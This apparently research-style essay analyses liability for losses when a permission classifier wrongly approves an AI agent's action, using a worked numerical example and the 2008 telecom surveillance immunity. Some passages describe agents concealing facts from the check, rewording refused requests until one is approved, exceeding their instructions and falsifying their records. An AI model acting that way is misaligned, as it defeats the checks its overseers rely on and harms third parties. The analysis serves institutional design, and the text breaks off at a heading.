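# Who pays when a classifier wrongly permits an AI agent's action

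## Who can pay when a permission check is wrong

AI agents are programs that take a general instruction, plan the steps and carry them out with little supervision. They act faster than a person can review, so a firm that runs one may use a separate system to permit or refuse its actions before it takes them. Some of those permissions will be wrong, and somebody will have to bear the loss.

When a permission check is wrong, the people who lose money may have had no part in requesting or granting the permission. Suppose a retail chain's purchasing agent is negotiating with a garden furniture maker, which has opened a shared folder for the talks. The folder contains the supplier's customer list, with names, addresses and phone numbers. The agent could get a cheaper freight quote by sending the list to a broker, so it asks for permission. The check wrongly allows this, even though the customers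 gave their details only for deliveries from the supplier. The broker's copy leaks, callers posing as the supplier contact people on the list, and several of them lose money. The retailer can point out that it asked first, and the firm behind the check can say that it only answered a question.

### What the check does

The check is a classifier, a system that assigns a description of something to one of a fixed set of classes, here permitted and forbidden. The classifier may be a list of rules, a language model or a human official. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules, describes a simple version in which a model proposes a refund and a rule either allows it or refuses it with a reason. Any refund above the model's authority limit is blocked. This limit is easy to apply because the decision depends only on the refund amount. The customer list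 is harder because the right answer depends on a contract, privacy law, and facts that the agent may or may not have included in its question.

The idea behind a permission check is older than AI agents. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) describes law as a shared public classification of conduct that lets ordinary people coordinate punishment. In its model, two buyers deal repeatedly with one seller, who can sometimes save money by delivering badly. No court can make the seller pay. A boycott by one buyer costs the seller less than the bad delivery saves, but a boycott by both costs more, so the buyers have to agree on what counts as bad. Each has private standards that the other cannot reproduce, so they need an institution whose public reasoning sorts deliveries into wrongful and not wrongful. The institution itself punishes nobody. The seller keeps the price whatever the verdict,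 and a buyer who received a worthless delivery gets nothing back, so the theory explains how a verdict can deter bad deliveries but does not provide for compensation.

Researchers have since built AI agents that look for such an institution and follow it. Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Modules*, simulated a farming village where named chieftains announce which fruit to harvest, and scripted villagers follow one chieftain and criticise anyone who does not. A language-model newcomer with an added component for learning which chieftain's announcements predict criticism picked the right fruit at least 90 per cent of the time. Without the component, it often failed to settle on that fruit. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) reported less encouraging results. Its newcomers had to infer arbitrary rules, such as using a made-up word in place of "because", from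 whether others in the group shared their reasoning or refused to. Memory of past rounds was not enough, and newcomers with an added component still copied the group's irrelevant habits along with its rules. These results give some reason to provide agents with an explicit check to consult. But no verdict in either experiment harms an outsider, so neither experiment bears on what should happen after a check wrongly permits an action.

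### The parties and what each controls

The retail chain is the operator, the firm that runs the agent and gains from what it does. It is also the asker, since the agent asks the question on its behalf. The retailer controls what the question discloses, including whether it mentions that the list holds private phone numbers or that the supplier marked the folder confidential. It can also take precautions after the classifier permits the action. It could have had its agent delete the phone numbers before sending the list, or looked into the broker's security.

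The provider is whoever supplies the verdict, which may be a model company, a public authority, a certifier or a screening firm. It controls how accurate and how strict its verdicts are. Some operators write their own checks, which makes them the provider too. The question of how to divide a loss between operator and provider arises only when the two are separate.

The victims, the people on the list, control very little. They can hang up on a suspicious caller, but they cannot see the question, the answer or the broker.

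That leaves the agent, which writes the question and carries out the action. Much of what the operator nominally controls therefore happens without anyone watching, and the retailer may not know what its agent left out of the question. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, treats this as an old problem from economics and agency law, in which one party acts for another and knows more than the other does. He doubts that the usual remedies, incentives and monitoring, will work well on systems that run at such speed and scale and whose decisions people cannot interpret.

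### Why the agent cannot pay

The agent that sent the list has no money and no standing in court. The law puts duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* compares demanding that AI follow the law, as it currently stands, to demanding that cows follow it. The agent's lack of duties also makes it harder to hold the party behind it liable as an employer. An employer is liable for what an employee does at work only if the employee committed a legal wrong, and an entity without legal duties cannot commit one.

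The institute proposes giving agents legal duties without rights. A simpler alternative is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. That test seems good enough for the customer list, since courts know how to judge a human buyer who forwards a confidential file. It works less well, as the institute argues, once agents copy themselves, hand tasks to the copies and deal with hundreds of people at once.

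The retailer might also owe damages for its own carelessness in deploying the agent, though the extent of that liability is disputed. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, observe that few legal regimes hold people liable for what they could not foresee or avoid, and an instruction as loose as "go make $1 million" leaves a lot unforeseen. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) take a stricter view in *Law at the Speed of AI*, which proposes a legal check on each action at the moment an agent takes it. They argue that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have made that kind of harm foreseeable, and that a firm cannot escape liability by pleading that it did not foresee exactly how the harm would happen. The stricter view looks right where an agent has access to other people's data, because a firm can foresee that a list of phone numbers might end up in the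 wrong hands without predicting this broker's leak.

Hadfield and Koh sketch two ways the law could give an agent something to lose: register every agent to a person or firm that answers for all its actions, or make agents legal persons with assets that a court can seize. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) also argues for registering and identifying autonomous agents. A register would let the furniture maker's customers find out whom to sue, but it wouldn't guarantee that they would win.

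A bond is a modest version of seizable assets. The operator deposits a sum before its agent may act. The money is still the operator's, but victims can draw on it even if the operator has gone bankrupt or vanished.

A platform or registry could bar the agent after a harmful act, but this wouldn't compensate the victims, and it would deter harm only if the agent or its operator responds to the threat. An operator that can start a fresh copy under a new name has little to fear, and Hadfield and Koh warn that agents might erase or falsify their own records. They also ask whether a breach of contract that may have been accidental should lead to permanent blacklisting. Such a ban would be hard to justify for an agent that acted because a classifier wrongly permitted it.

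For now, then, the bill goes to the retailer, the provider or the customers, or to a pool that some of them finance.

### Four rules for the loss

Under immunity, an asker who received permission owes nothing for the harm. The retailer only has to show that it received permission, and the people on the list bear the loss unless someone else is liable.

Under negligence with a reliance defence, the retailer pays if it failed to take reasonable care, unless it disclosed the relevant facts, stayed within the permission and had no reason to doubt the classifier's answer. It would lose the defence if the agent never mentioned the phone numbers, or sent the list to a marketing firm as well as the broker. If the defence succeeds and the provider owes nothing either, the victims are as badly off as under immunity.

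Under provider liability, whoever gave the verdict pays for the harm. The strong form makes the provider pay for harm from every false permission, while the weaker form makes it pay only when it was careless. Either way, the provider can try to recover the cost through its fees, so operators may end up paying part of it in advance.

A compensation fund uses money from fees or levies to pay victims without requiring proof of fault. Insurance can work differently. An ordinary liability policy covers only what the policyholder owes, so it pays nothing on behalf of a retailer that is immune from liability. Both funds and insurance often include a deductible, the part of the loss that the compensated or insured party still bears, usually to give that party a reason to be careful.

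These rules can overlap. A fund might pay the customers at once and then claim the money back from a careless provider.

### What a yes changes

Permission can have different legal effects, and much confusion comes from treating them as one. It may protect the retailer only from punishment, so the regulator cannot fine it but customers can still sue. It may also bar the customers' claims for damages. Or it may serve only as evidence, in which case a court considers what the retailer asked and what answer it received when deciding whether the retailer took reasonable care.

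Permission that excuses someone from punishment does not necessarily bar claims for damages, though the two are easily confused because "it was allowed" sounds like an answer to both the regulator and the customers. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) uses a foraging game, built on Hadfield's framework, in which a classification organises punishment without settling damages. The game marks any agent that eats a forbidden berry, and agents can fire a punishing beam at each other. An agent gains a net 15 points for hitting a marked agent and loses 20 for hitting an unmarked one. The target loses 35 either way, but when an offender is punished, the shooter benefits rather than anyone the offence hurt.

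A private firm's approval also cannot, on its own, take away the claim of a stranger who never agreed to the check. Only a statute or a court could do that. Under strict liability, which requires payment without proof of carelessness, the approval would not affect what the retailer owes. Blycha and colleagues call strict liability for whoever deploys an agent an open question. They also warn that it would deter firms from using agents at all unless those firms had a way to manage and insure the risk.

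### Two errors, and the difference between accuracy and strictness

The check in the example gave a false permission, meaning it allowed an action that was forbidden or harmful. The opposite error is a wrongful refusal, which blocks an action that is allowed and harmless. If the agent had tried to send the broker only a count of deliveries per region and the check had refused, the retailer would have lost a cheaper quote, but nobody would have sued. Because wrongful refusals rarely lead to lawsuits, a rule that makes the provider pay only for false permissions gives it a reason to refuse more often.

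Suppose that the provider estimates the chance of harm for each request and refuses any request whose estimate is above a threshold. The estimates are calibrated if they match what happens, so that about one in twenty of the requests rated at 5 per cent end in harm. A perfectly calibrated provider with a threshold of 10 per cent will permit requests that it rates at 8 per cent, and about eight in every hundred of those will do harm. This happens because the provider accepted a risk that other people bear, not because its estimates were wrong. A single false permission therefore does not show that the provider was careless.

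If the provider drops its threshold to 2 per cent, it stops those eight harmful actions along with the ninety-two harmless ones, which makes it stricter but no more accurate. Accuracy also requires more than good calibration. A provider that gave every request the average rate of harm would be well calibrated but useless, because it couldn't distinguish a request involving the customer list from an order for paper clips. Provider liability is meant to get providers to learn to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but they may just refuse more requests.

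### What a rule does to behaviour

Whoever pays this time, the rule changes what people do next time, and a comparison of the rules has to follow four effects.

The quality of the classifier's verdict depends most on whether the agent asks honestly, because the verdict can be no better than the facts in the question. If approval gives the retailer immunity regardless of what the agent disclosed, the retailer gains when its agent leaves out the phone numbers. A reliance defence removes protection in that case, but it leads to a later dispute over what the agent knew and disclosed.

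Agents may ask for permission too often or too rarely. If approval is easy to get and protects the retailer well, agents will submit every action, however minor. If a refusal stays on file and a court might later hold it against the retailer, the retailer may prefer that its agent never ask.

Precautions after a classifier permits an action are the easiest to overlook, because permission seems to settle the matter. Even then, deleting the phone numbers would have cost the retailer almost nothing. But if the retailer owes nothing for the harm, it has little financial reason to take that precaution.

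A provider's accuracy depends on which errors cost it money. A provider that pays for none of the harm, and sells its verdicts to operators who prefer approvals, has a commercial reason to be lenient.

Scholars have written very little about who should pay when a classifier wrongly permits an AI agent's action. Kolt asks in general terms who should be liable when an agent does harm, and Blycha and colleagues list remaining common-law liability among the limits of their own design. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) concedes that knowledge of how autonomous agents respond to institutional rules is limited, which matters because a liability rule works largely through such responses. Tax offices, ship inspectors, banks and land registries have long answered questions from people and firms, and others have relied on those answers. Most of the evidence about who should pay comes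 from what happened when the answers were wrong.

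## One example worked through under each rule

Suppose firms like the retail chain send one classifier 10,000 requests in a year. All the figures in this example are invented. Each action is worth $100 to the operator requesting it, but 500 of the 10,000 would each cost a stranger $4,000, and nobody can tell for certain which ones.

Without any check, the operators would gain $1 million and strangers would lose $2 million. A perfect classifier would permit the 9,500 harmless actions and refuse the 500 harmful ones, for a gain of $950,000 and no loss to strangers. A real classifier permits some harmful actions and refuses some harmless ones, and its threshold determines how many of each. The classifier in this example makes 100 false permissions and 95 wrongful refusals with a lenient threshold, 25 and 475 with a middle threshold, and 5 and 2,850 with a strict one.

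### What the errors cost

A wrongful refusal costs $100, the gain the operator misses. A false permission costs $3,900, because the stranger loses $4,000 while the operator gains $100. Excluding the operator's gain because it came at the stranger's expense would raise the cost of each false permission to $4,000, but the ranking would stay the same.

| Threshold | False permissions | Wrongful refusals | Approvals | Cost of the errors |
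|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 100 | 95 | 9,505 | $399,500 |
| Middle | 25 | 475 | 9,050 | $145,000 |
| Strict | 5 | 2,850 | 6,655 | $304,500 |

The middle threshold is best. A provider that moves from the lenient threshold to the middle one refuses 455 more requests, 75 of which would have done harm. Operators give up $45,500, and strangers avoid losing $300,000. If the provider then moves to the strict threshold, it refuses another 2,395 requests, of which only 20 would have done harm. Operators give up another $239,500 to save strangers $80,000.

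Even with the best threshold, 25 strangers lose a total of $100,000. This figure assumes that the provider picks the middle threshold and that askers tell the truth. The choice between the four rules is more than a matter of fairness because it affects both of these behaviors, as well as who bears the loss.

The table also leaves out the cost of administering a rule. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Schäfer and Schönenberger, 1998) describes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's aim for accident law as minimising the combined cost of accidents, prevention, insurance and administration. If a rule produced the middle threshold but required a $10,000 lawsuit for each victim, it would cost $250,000 to transfer $100,000.

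### Which threshold the provider chooses

An ideal provider would permit an action whenever its benefit, B, exceeds its expected harm. The expected harm is p × H, where p is the chance of harm and H is its size, so the provider would permit the action when p is below B/H. In this example B is $100 and H is $4,000, so the threshold is 2.5 per cent.

The provider usually receives only part of the benefit and pays for only part of the harm. Suppose that it receives a share b of the benefit through its fee and bears a share a of the harm. It gains from permitting an action when p × a × H is less than b × B, so it permits when

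p < (b/a) × (B/H).

This matches the ideal only when a equals b. A provider that collects 40 per cent of the benefit and pays for all the harm will refuse any action with more than a 1 per cent risk of harm. If only one victim in five makes a claim, the same provider pays for a fifth of the harm and permits any action with a risk below 5 per cent. If it pays for none of the harm, it will permit the action at any level of risk, though it might still refuse to protect its reputation.

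The provider's choice therefore depends on both how it is paid and what it owes. The next table shows its yearly income under three arrangements, after any payments to victims but before running costs.

| Threshold | Immune, $40 per approval | Fully liable, flat fee of $300,000 | Fully liable, $40 per approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | $380,200 | –$100,000 | –$19,800 |
| Middle | $362,000 | $200,000 | $262,000 |
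| Strict | $266,200 | $280,000 | $246,200 |

A provider that is immune from liability and paid per approval chooses the lenient threshold, because it earns $40 from each extra approval and third parties bear the harm. A fully liable provider on a flat fee chooses the strict threshold. It earns nothing from an approval and might have to pay $4,000 for it, so it would refuse every action if its customers accepted that.

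The fully liable provider that earns $40 per approval chooses the middle threshold, as it would at any fee from about $34 to $100. It collects 2,395 more fees under the middle threshold than under the strict one but pays $80,000 more in damages, so the fee has to exceed $33.40. The upper limit is $100 because operators won't pay more than that for permission to do something worth $100. The range is this wide only because the example has just three thresholds. If the provider could set any threshold, it would choose the right one only if it received the whole $100.

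Competition could undo this arrangement. At the middle threshold the provider breaks even at about $11 per approval, and rivals would push the fee towards that level. Once the fee fell below $33.40, each provider would earn more by becoming strict. One remedy is to keep the fee per approval high and have the provider return a fixed sum to its customers each year. Because this sum doesn't depend on the number of approvals, it doesn't affect the choice of threshold. Some firms that screen card payments for fraud charge per approval and cover the losses.

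Liability only for carelessness looks better on this point. Suppose a court treats any threshold looser than the middle one as careless. A provider paid per approval then chooses the middle threshold at any fee that operators would accept, because a lenient threshold would bring in at most $45,500 more and expose it to $400,000 in damages. However, the court has to find out what the threshold was. It can't tell from one leaked customer list, so the victim would need the provider's records on thousands of other requests. If the provider was careful, the 25 victims receive no damages.

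Liability also affects whether the provider improves its classifier. Suppose better training would cut false permissions at the middle threshold from 25 to 15 without adding wrongful refusals. Society would gain $39,000. The fully liable provider, paid $40 per approval, would gain $39,600, so it has about the right incentive to pay for the training. The immune provider would lose $400 in fees on the ten harmful actions it would no longer approve.

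A compensation fund doesn't change the provider's choice if every request carries the same levy. A provider that is paid per approval and otherwise immune stays lenient, and the fund pays victims $400,000, or $40 per request. The victims are much better off than under immunity, but there are four times as many of them as there should be. A levy that rose with each provider's own false permissions would fix this and work much like provider liability.

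### What the asker leaves out

So far the retailer's agent has been honest with the provider. Now suppose the agent knows that the supplier marked its folder confidential, which raises the chance of harm from sending the customer list to 30 per cent. The provider would refuse if it knew this, but the agent leaves it out and gets permission. The retailer gains $100, while strangers face an expected loss of $1,200.

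Under immunity the retailer keeps the $100. If operators concealed facts like this in 100 harmful requests that the middle threshold would otherwise have caught, false permissions would rise from 25 to 125, and the cost of errors from $145,000 to $535,000. That is more than errors would cost under the lenient threshold with honest operators, so a rule that encourages concealment can do more damage than a badly chosen threshold.

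Under a reliance defence, the retailer loses its protection if someone discovers the omission. Its expected cost is $1,200 multiplied by the chance of discovery, which exceeds the $100 gain once that chance is above one in twelve. That threshold may be hard to reach, because a victim has to trace a scam call to the broker's leak and the broker's list to the retailer, then sue, and then show what information the agent had when it requested permission.

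Under provider liability, the victim doesn't need to know what the agent concealed, because the provider pays either way. But the retailer can then conceal facts at the provider's expense, so the provider needs a right to recover the money from a dishonest asker. The same one-in-twelve figure applies to that claim, and the provider is better placed to bring it because it has the question on file. A fund would need a similar right and access to the provider's records.

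The calculation treats concealment as the operator's decision. If the agent omits a fact on its own, the prospect of paying gives the operator a reason to test what the agent discloses, but this helps only if the operator can detect such omissions.

### Operators that cannot pay

The one-in-twelve figure also holds only if the retailer has $4,000. Economists call a party "judgment-proof" if it can't pay what a court orders, and such a party is hard to deter. An operator with only $1,000 can lose no more than that, so its expected cost from concealment is $300 (30 per cent of $1,000) multiplied by the chance of discovery. Concealment loses money only if that chance exceeds one in three. An operator with less than about $333 gains from concealment even if discovery is certain.

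This problem could be common among AI agents, because a firm can set up a subsidiary that owns almost nothing to run the agent. A bond would help, but the operator must have at least about $3,300 at stake if the chance of discovery is one in ten, and a bond large enough for one claim may not cover a second or third. Compulsory insurance would cover more claims, but unless the insurer can refuse to cover concealment or charge the operator for it, the operator still has no reason to be honest, even though the victims are paid.

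Providers may be judgment-proof too. The middle threshold produces $100,000 in claims in an ordinary year, and they may arrive together if the classifier makes the same mistake for many operators. A provider that would go bankrupt at $50,000 will give too little weight to losses beyond that, so it can set the threshold too leniently even if it is legally liable for all losses.

### Care after permission

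Suppose the agent discloses everything and the provider estimates the chance of harm at 2 per cent. This is below 2.5 per cent, so permission is correct. The retailer could spend $10 to look into the broker's security and reduce the chance of harm to 1 per cent. That would reduce expected harm by $40, so the retailer ought to do it.

Under immunity the retailer skips the check, because it would spend $10 and save nothing. A reliance defence produces the same result, because the retailer has already met its conditions. A legislature could add a condition that the asker take cheap precautions after receiving permission. Courts would then have to decide which precautions count, and operators would lose some of the certainty that made asking attractive.

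Full provider liability doesn't make the retailer careful either, but it gives the provider a reason to ask for a check. The provider expects to pay $80 on this request and would save $40 if the retailer looked into the broker. It could permit the action only if the retailer does so, or cover the $10 cost of the check. This works if the provider can verify that the retailer made the check, which is easier when the agent has to submit a document than when it only has to say so.

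A fund or insurance policy that covers the whole loss also leads the retailer to skip the check. With a deductible, the check saves the retailer on average 1 per cent of the deductible, which exceeds the $10 cost only if the deductible is above $1,000. The retailer therefore has to bear more than a quarter of the loss. If only half the victims made claims, the deductible would have to exceed $2,000. Some funds make the victim bear the first part of a loss, but that wouldn't lead to more care here because the people on the customer list couldn't have looked into the broker. The deductible has to fall on the retailer.

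### Who stops asking

At the middle threshold, a fully liable provider pays out $100,000 on 10,000 requests, so it has to charge an extra $10 per request. This charge shifts an existing cost to the operators from the strangers who bore it under immunity.

There is a good argument for making operators bear it. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) shows that a party that pays for all the harm it causes has a reason to consider how often it acts as well as how carefully. An operator protected by a reliance defence considers only how carefully it acts, so it would take an approved action worth $5 even though approved actions do about $11 of harm on average. If the operator had to pay the extra $10, it would no longer have a reason to ask about an action worth so little.

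That works if operators have to ask. If they can act without asking, some will, and which operators do so matters more than how many. An operator that asks gets permission about nine times in ten, so a request is worth $90.50 on average, or $80.50 after the extra charge. An operator that acts unchecked gains $100 each time and causes $200 of expected harm, so it does better unchecked if its chance of having to pay for that harm is below 9.75 per cent. Without the charge, the threshold would be 4.75 per cent, so the charge roughly doubles the range in which an operator gains by skipping the check.

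Operators that victims can't find, or that have nothing to lose, are the most likely to skip the classifier's check. A judgment-proof operator wouldn't ask for one even if the provider charged nothing, because the classifier might refuse the action, and immunity would only protect the operator from damages it can't pay anyway. Immunity therefore attracts operators with assets, even though strangers most need the check on operators that have none.

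Very safe operators leave too. An operator that would pay in full for any harm is better off without the check if fewer than about four in a thousand of its actions are harmful, because the charge and the wrongful refusals cost it more than the check saves. Society loses little from these departures. But if the operators behind 5,000 harmless requests left, the other 5,000 requests would still produce 25 false permissions. The charge per request would then rise from $10 to $20, and more of the safer operators would leave. A provider can slow this by charging less to operators with good records.

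The value of the action also matters. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 1997) considers people who can pay to find out how the law treats what they plan to do. Those with little to gain give up the plan, those with a great deal to gain go ahead without asking, and those in between pay for the information and follow it. Operators divide in the same way. An operator that faces the average 5 per cent risk, pays in full for harm it does unchecked and pays $10 to ask will ask about actions worth between about $11 and $2,000. Above $2,000 it acts unchecked because it would lose too much from a refusal. Acting unchecked need not be a mistake, since the ideal threshold for a $2,000 action is 50 per cent and a provider that knew the action's value would refuse very little. But providers often have to rely on the operator for that value, and the operator has a reason to exaggerate it.

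### What economists found about advice before acting

Economists have studied whether people ask lawyers for too much or too little advice. *Legal Advice about Contemplated Acts* (Shavell, 1988) was an early economic analysis of advice sought before acting. *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process* (Shavell, 2003) explains the reasoning with a firm that can release waste into a river or pay to take it to a dump, and doesn't know whether releasing it would be unlawful. Advice is worth something to the firm only if it might change the firm's decision. Its private value is the money the firm expects to save by the change, and its social value also includes the effects on everyone else.

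Kaplow and Shavell (1992), in *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice*, find that when liability is determined correctly, parties seek the right amount of legal advice about it under strict liability and too much under negligence.

An example from Shavell shows why. A party learns from a lawyer about a precaution that reduces expected harm from $15,000 to $5,000. Under strict liability, the party's expected damages fall by $10,000, the same amount as the harm. Under negligence, taking the precaution also frees the party from paying for the remaining $5,000 of harm, because the party is no longer careless. It saves $15,000 in damages while expected harm falls by only $10,000, so it will pay too much for the advice. A party may also learn that it has been taking more care than the law requires. It can then drop the extra care and save the whole cost, while other people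 bear the added risk.

Suppose the retailer doesn't know that the law would expect it to make the $10 check on the broker. Under strict liability, learning this is worth $30 to the retailer and $30 to society, since the check costs $10 and reduces expected harm by $40. Under negligence, it is worth $70 to the retailer, which avoids the full $80 of expected damages by spending $10. The retailer would then pay $50 for legal advice that is worth only $30 to society.

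Strict liability also removes the retailer's incentive to hide facts from the classifier. If the retailer had to pay for any harm regardless of the classifier's verdict, it would use the verdict only as information. Concealing the confidential marking would make that information less reliable, gaining the retailer $100 but adding $1,200 to its expected damages. This strengthens the case for making operators strictly liable, at least for operators that can pay.

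But these results depend on assumptions that don't hold for permission checks. Shavell starts his comparison by assuming that victims always sue and recover their full loss. He also estimates that a modest lawsuit takes 20 hours of a lawyer's time at $250 an hour, or $5,000. At that price, a stranger who lost $4,000 wouldn't sue even if certain to win. In another of Shavell's examples, victims lose $1,000 and a suit costs them $3,000. Nobody sues, so injurers don't take a $10 precaution that would cut the chance of an accident from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. In such cases advice can make things worse, because a firm may learn that it can break the law without consequences. A fund that pays small claims without a lawsuit would at least compensate these victims, and a provider or operator could be required to reimburse the fund.

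Legal advice in the model also tells a client what it owes without changing the amount, but under an immunity rule the classifier's permission changes what the operator owes. The operator is then paying for protection as well as information. It will want that protection even when it already knows the action is harmful, and may want it most in those cases.

Shavell also assumes that lawyers are truthful and try to give good advice, and notes that they risk their reputation and a malpractice claim if they don't. An immune provider paid per approval risks much less when it wrongly approves an action.

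The most worrying difference concerns errors. Kaplow and Shavell find that when advice identifies mistakes the legal system is expected to make, parties seek too much advice under both strict liability and negligence. An agent can easily look for a classifier's mistakes by rewording a refused request and asking again. The middle threshold permits 5 per cent of harmful requests. If each rewording had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, which is a simplification, an agent would more likely than not get permission within 14 attempts. Under immunity it would then be free to act. A reliance defence should count earlier refusals as a reason to doubt later permission, and the provider should keep a record of them.

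Shavell argues that confidentiality usually matters little for advice sought before acting, because disclosing it wouldn't hurt the client. But an insurer that saw a recorded refusal might charge the operator more. Bajtelsmit and Thistle find that when insurance is available, information about risk can have negative value to the party that obtains it, because an insurer may then class that party as a worse risk. This can happen under strict liability as well as negligence. An operator might therefore avoid a useful check to keep its premium down.

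### What the parties can change by contract

The provider and operator can agree to depart from the law's choice of who pays. *Economic Analysis of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) credits the economist Ronald Coase's 1960 work on liability for harms to others. Coase argued that parties who can bargain easily will agree on the arrangement that leaves them best off together, whoever the law makes responsible at the start.

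In the example, "together" means the operators and the provider. If neither owes the victims anything, they gain $100 from every approval and agree on the lenient threshold, which is worth $950,500 to them, compared with $905,000 for the middle one. If either is liable for all the harm, the lenient threshold leaves them with $550,500, the middle one with $805,000 and the strict one with $645,500. They then have a reason to agree on the middle threshold, whichever of them is liable. A liable provider can charge $10 more per request, and a liable operator can pay the provider $10 for a guarantee.

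The strangers can't join this bargain. Under the lenient threshold, the 75 people whom the middle threshold would save from harm lose $300,000 in total. Switching to the middle threshold would cost operators only $45,500, so if each of the 75 paid them about $610 to switch, everyone would be better off. But nobody can collect the money, because nobody knows who the 75 are until the harm has happened. The law therefore has to make someone in the bargain liable for the victims' losses.

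Contracts between the provider and operator also have limits, because an operator can't easily tell which threshold it is paying for. If it sends 100 requests a year, it should expect one false permission a year under the lenient threshold and one every four years under the middle one, so it could take many years to notice that the provider isn't using the promised threshold. To notice sooner, it would need an auditor or access to the provider's results across all customers.

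The contract might also require the operator to reimburse the provider for every claim. A provider paid per approval would then prefer the lenient threshold, just as an immune provider would. But if the operator has no assets, its promise to reimburse is worthless, and the provider still has to pay the victims. That gives the provider a reason to ask for a deposit or turn the operator away. If the law made only the operator liable, the provider could keep approving its requests and collecting the fees, and the victims would have nobody to collect from.

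## Immunity after an official assurance: phone companies and US surveillance

In 2008 the US Congress gave immunity to phone companies that had helped the government monitor communications after officials assured them in letters that this was lawful. The companies' customers, who had never seen the letters, were suing them. Unlike in the customer list case, the government that gave the verdict also wanted the companies to act, so it had a strong interest in saying yes.

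### The letters and the lawsuits

Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts communications, to conduct surveillance inside the country without court orders. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) had created a special court to approve such surveillance, and the program bypassed it. The NSA needed help from the companies that ran the networks, and officials regularly sent them letters.

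The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reviewed all of these letters and described them in *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 Amendments Act of 2007* (2007). In every letter, officials told the company that the President had authorised the activities. In all but one, they added that the Attorney General, the government's chief law officer, had determined that the activities were lawful. In the remaining letter, which covered less than sixty days, they attributed that determination to the President's own Counsel.

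Federal law already protected a company that had either a court order or a written certification from the Attorney General or another specified official. The certification had to confirm that the law required no warrant, that the request met all statutory requirements and that the government needed the specific help. As the committee describes them, the letters offered a looser assurance.

Newspapers revealed the program in December 2005. In *Hepting v. AT&T* and dozens of similar cases, customers alleged that the companies had given the government access to nearly all the communications passing through their domestic facilities. By October 2007 more than forty suits were before one federal court in California, and together they sought hundreds of billions of dollars.

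The companies had trouble defending themselves because the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence that would endanger national security. It claimed the privilege over whether any particular company had helped, so a company couldn't show the judge a valid certification or prove that it hadn't helped.

### What the 2008 law required

Congress responded with a procedure for dismissing the suits, now in the part of the U.S. Code headed *Protection of Persons Assisting the Government*. First, the Attorney General (or an acting or deputy Attorney General, but no one else) must certify to the court that at least one of five grounds applies.

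Three of the grounds cover help under a court order, a statutory certification or a statutory directive. Another covers companies that gave no help at all. Congress wrote the remaining ground for the post-2001 program, and it has these conditions:

- The President authorised the activity between 11 September 2001 and 17 January 2007, and its purpose was to detect or prevent a terrorist attack on the United States.
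- The company received a written request from the Attorney General, or from the head or deputy head of an intelligence agency.
- The request indicated that the President had authorised the activity and that someone had determined it to be lawful.

The law doesn't specify who had to make that determination, so a letter citing the President's Counsel could qualify if the right official sent it. The determination also doesn't have to be correct. The company doesn't have to show it believed the letter, because the Intelligence Committee treated the letter as sufficient grounds for good faith.

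The judge must then dismiss the suit if "substantial evidence" supports the certification. Under this deferential test, a judge can uphold a certification without being convinced by it. If the Attorney General declares that disclosure would harm national security, the judge reviews the material without the customers or their lawyers and must not reveal which ground for dismissal applied. Customers can submit evidence and argue points of law, but they can't see anything classified. The law also bars states from investigating or penalising the companies for helping the government.

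Under a reliance defence, the missing statutory paperwork or the change of lawyer might have counted as a reason to doubt the assurance. The 2008 law requires only a written request for the help.

Attorney General Michael Mukasey filed his certification soon after the law passed, and the trial court dismissed the suits in 2009. The customers appealed on constitutional grounds, arguing that Congress had let the Attorney General set aside the law case by case, and that he was biased because he had publicly supported immunity. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both arguments in *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation* (2011). It reasoned that the Attorney General was triggering a defence that Congress had written, and that he certified facts rather than judging the case. The customers hadn't appealed the finding that the evidence supported his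 certification, so the court didn't examine that evidence.

### What became of the claims against the government

The immunity covered only those who had helped the government. Senator Christopher Bond and three Republican colleagues wrote in the Intelligence Committee's report that anyone who believed the government had violated their rights was free to sue it. The Ninth Circuit relied on the same point when it held that Congress had not barred the customers from court.

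The plaintiffs in *Hepting* had already filed such a suit, *Jewel v. NSA*, in September 2008. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jewel v. National Security Agency*, a judge dismissed it in January 2010 for lack of standing, because the plaintiffs had not shown that the alleged violation affected them personally. The appeals court revived the case on 29 December 2011, the same day it upheld the companies' immunity. A claim that the immunity was an unconstitutional taking of the customers' right to sue failed that day for lack of jurisdiction, according to FindLaw's summary of the ruling (2011).

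*Jewel* continued for another decade. In September 2018 the plaintiffs opposed a government motion to end the case, and in May 2019 they appealed, according to the court file in *Jewel Excerpts of Record Vol. 1* (2019), compiled by EFF, the digital-rights group that represented them. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them in 2021, again on standing, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022. Customers had difficulty proving that the government had collected their communications because of the same secrecy that had made it hard for companies to prove their innocence.

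Even plaintiffs with better evidence recovered no damages. The government had accidentally given an Islamic charity's lawyers a classified document suggesting it was monitoring them. A trial judge awarded two of the lawyers about $20,000 each. In *Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Obama* (2012), the Ninth Circuit reversed the award because Congress had not waived the government's own immunity from damages under the relevant section of FISA. The judges acknowledged that the plaintiffs had faced "a moving and shrinking target" since 2006.

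The customers therefore bore whatever loss the surveillance caused. It is still disputed how large that loss was and whether the letters were false permissions. Bond and his colleagues considered the program lawful and thought the plaintiffs had suffered no actual damages. Neither *Hepting* nor *Jewel* produced a ruling on whether the surveillance was legal. Immunity can block a suit for damages, which is one of the few ways to find out whether a verdict was wrong, and the worked example leaves out this drawback.

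### Whether companies needed immunity to cooperate

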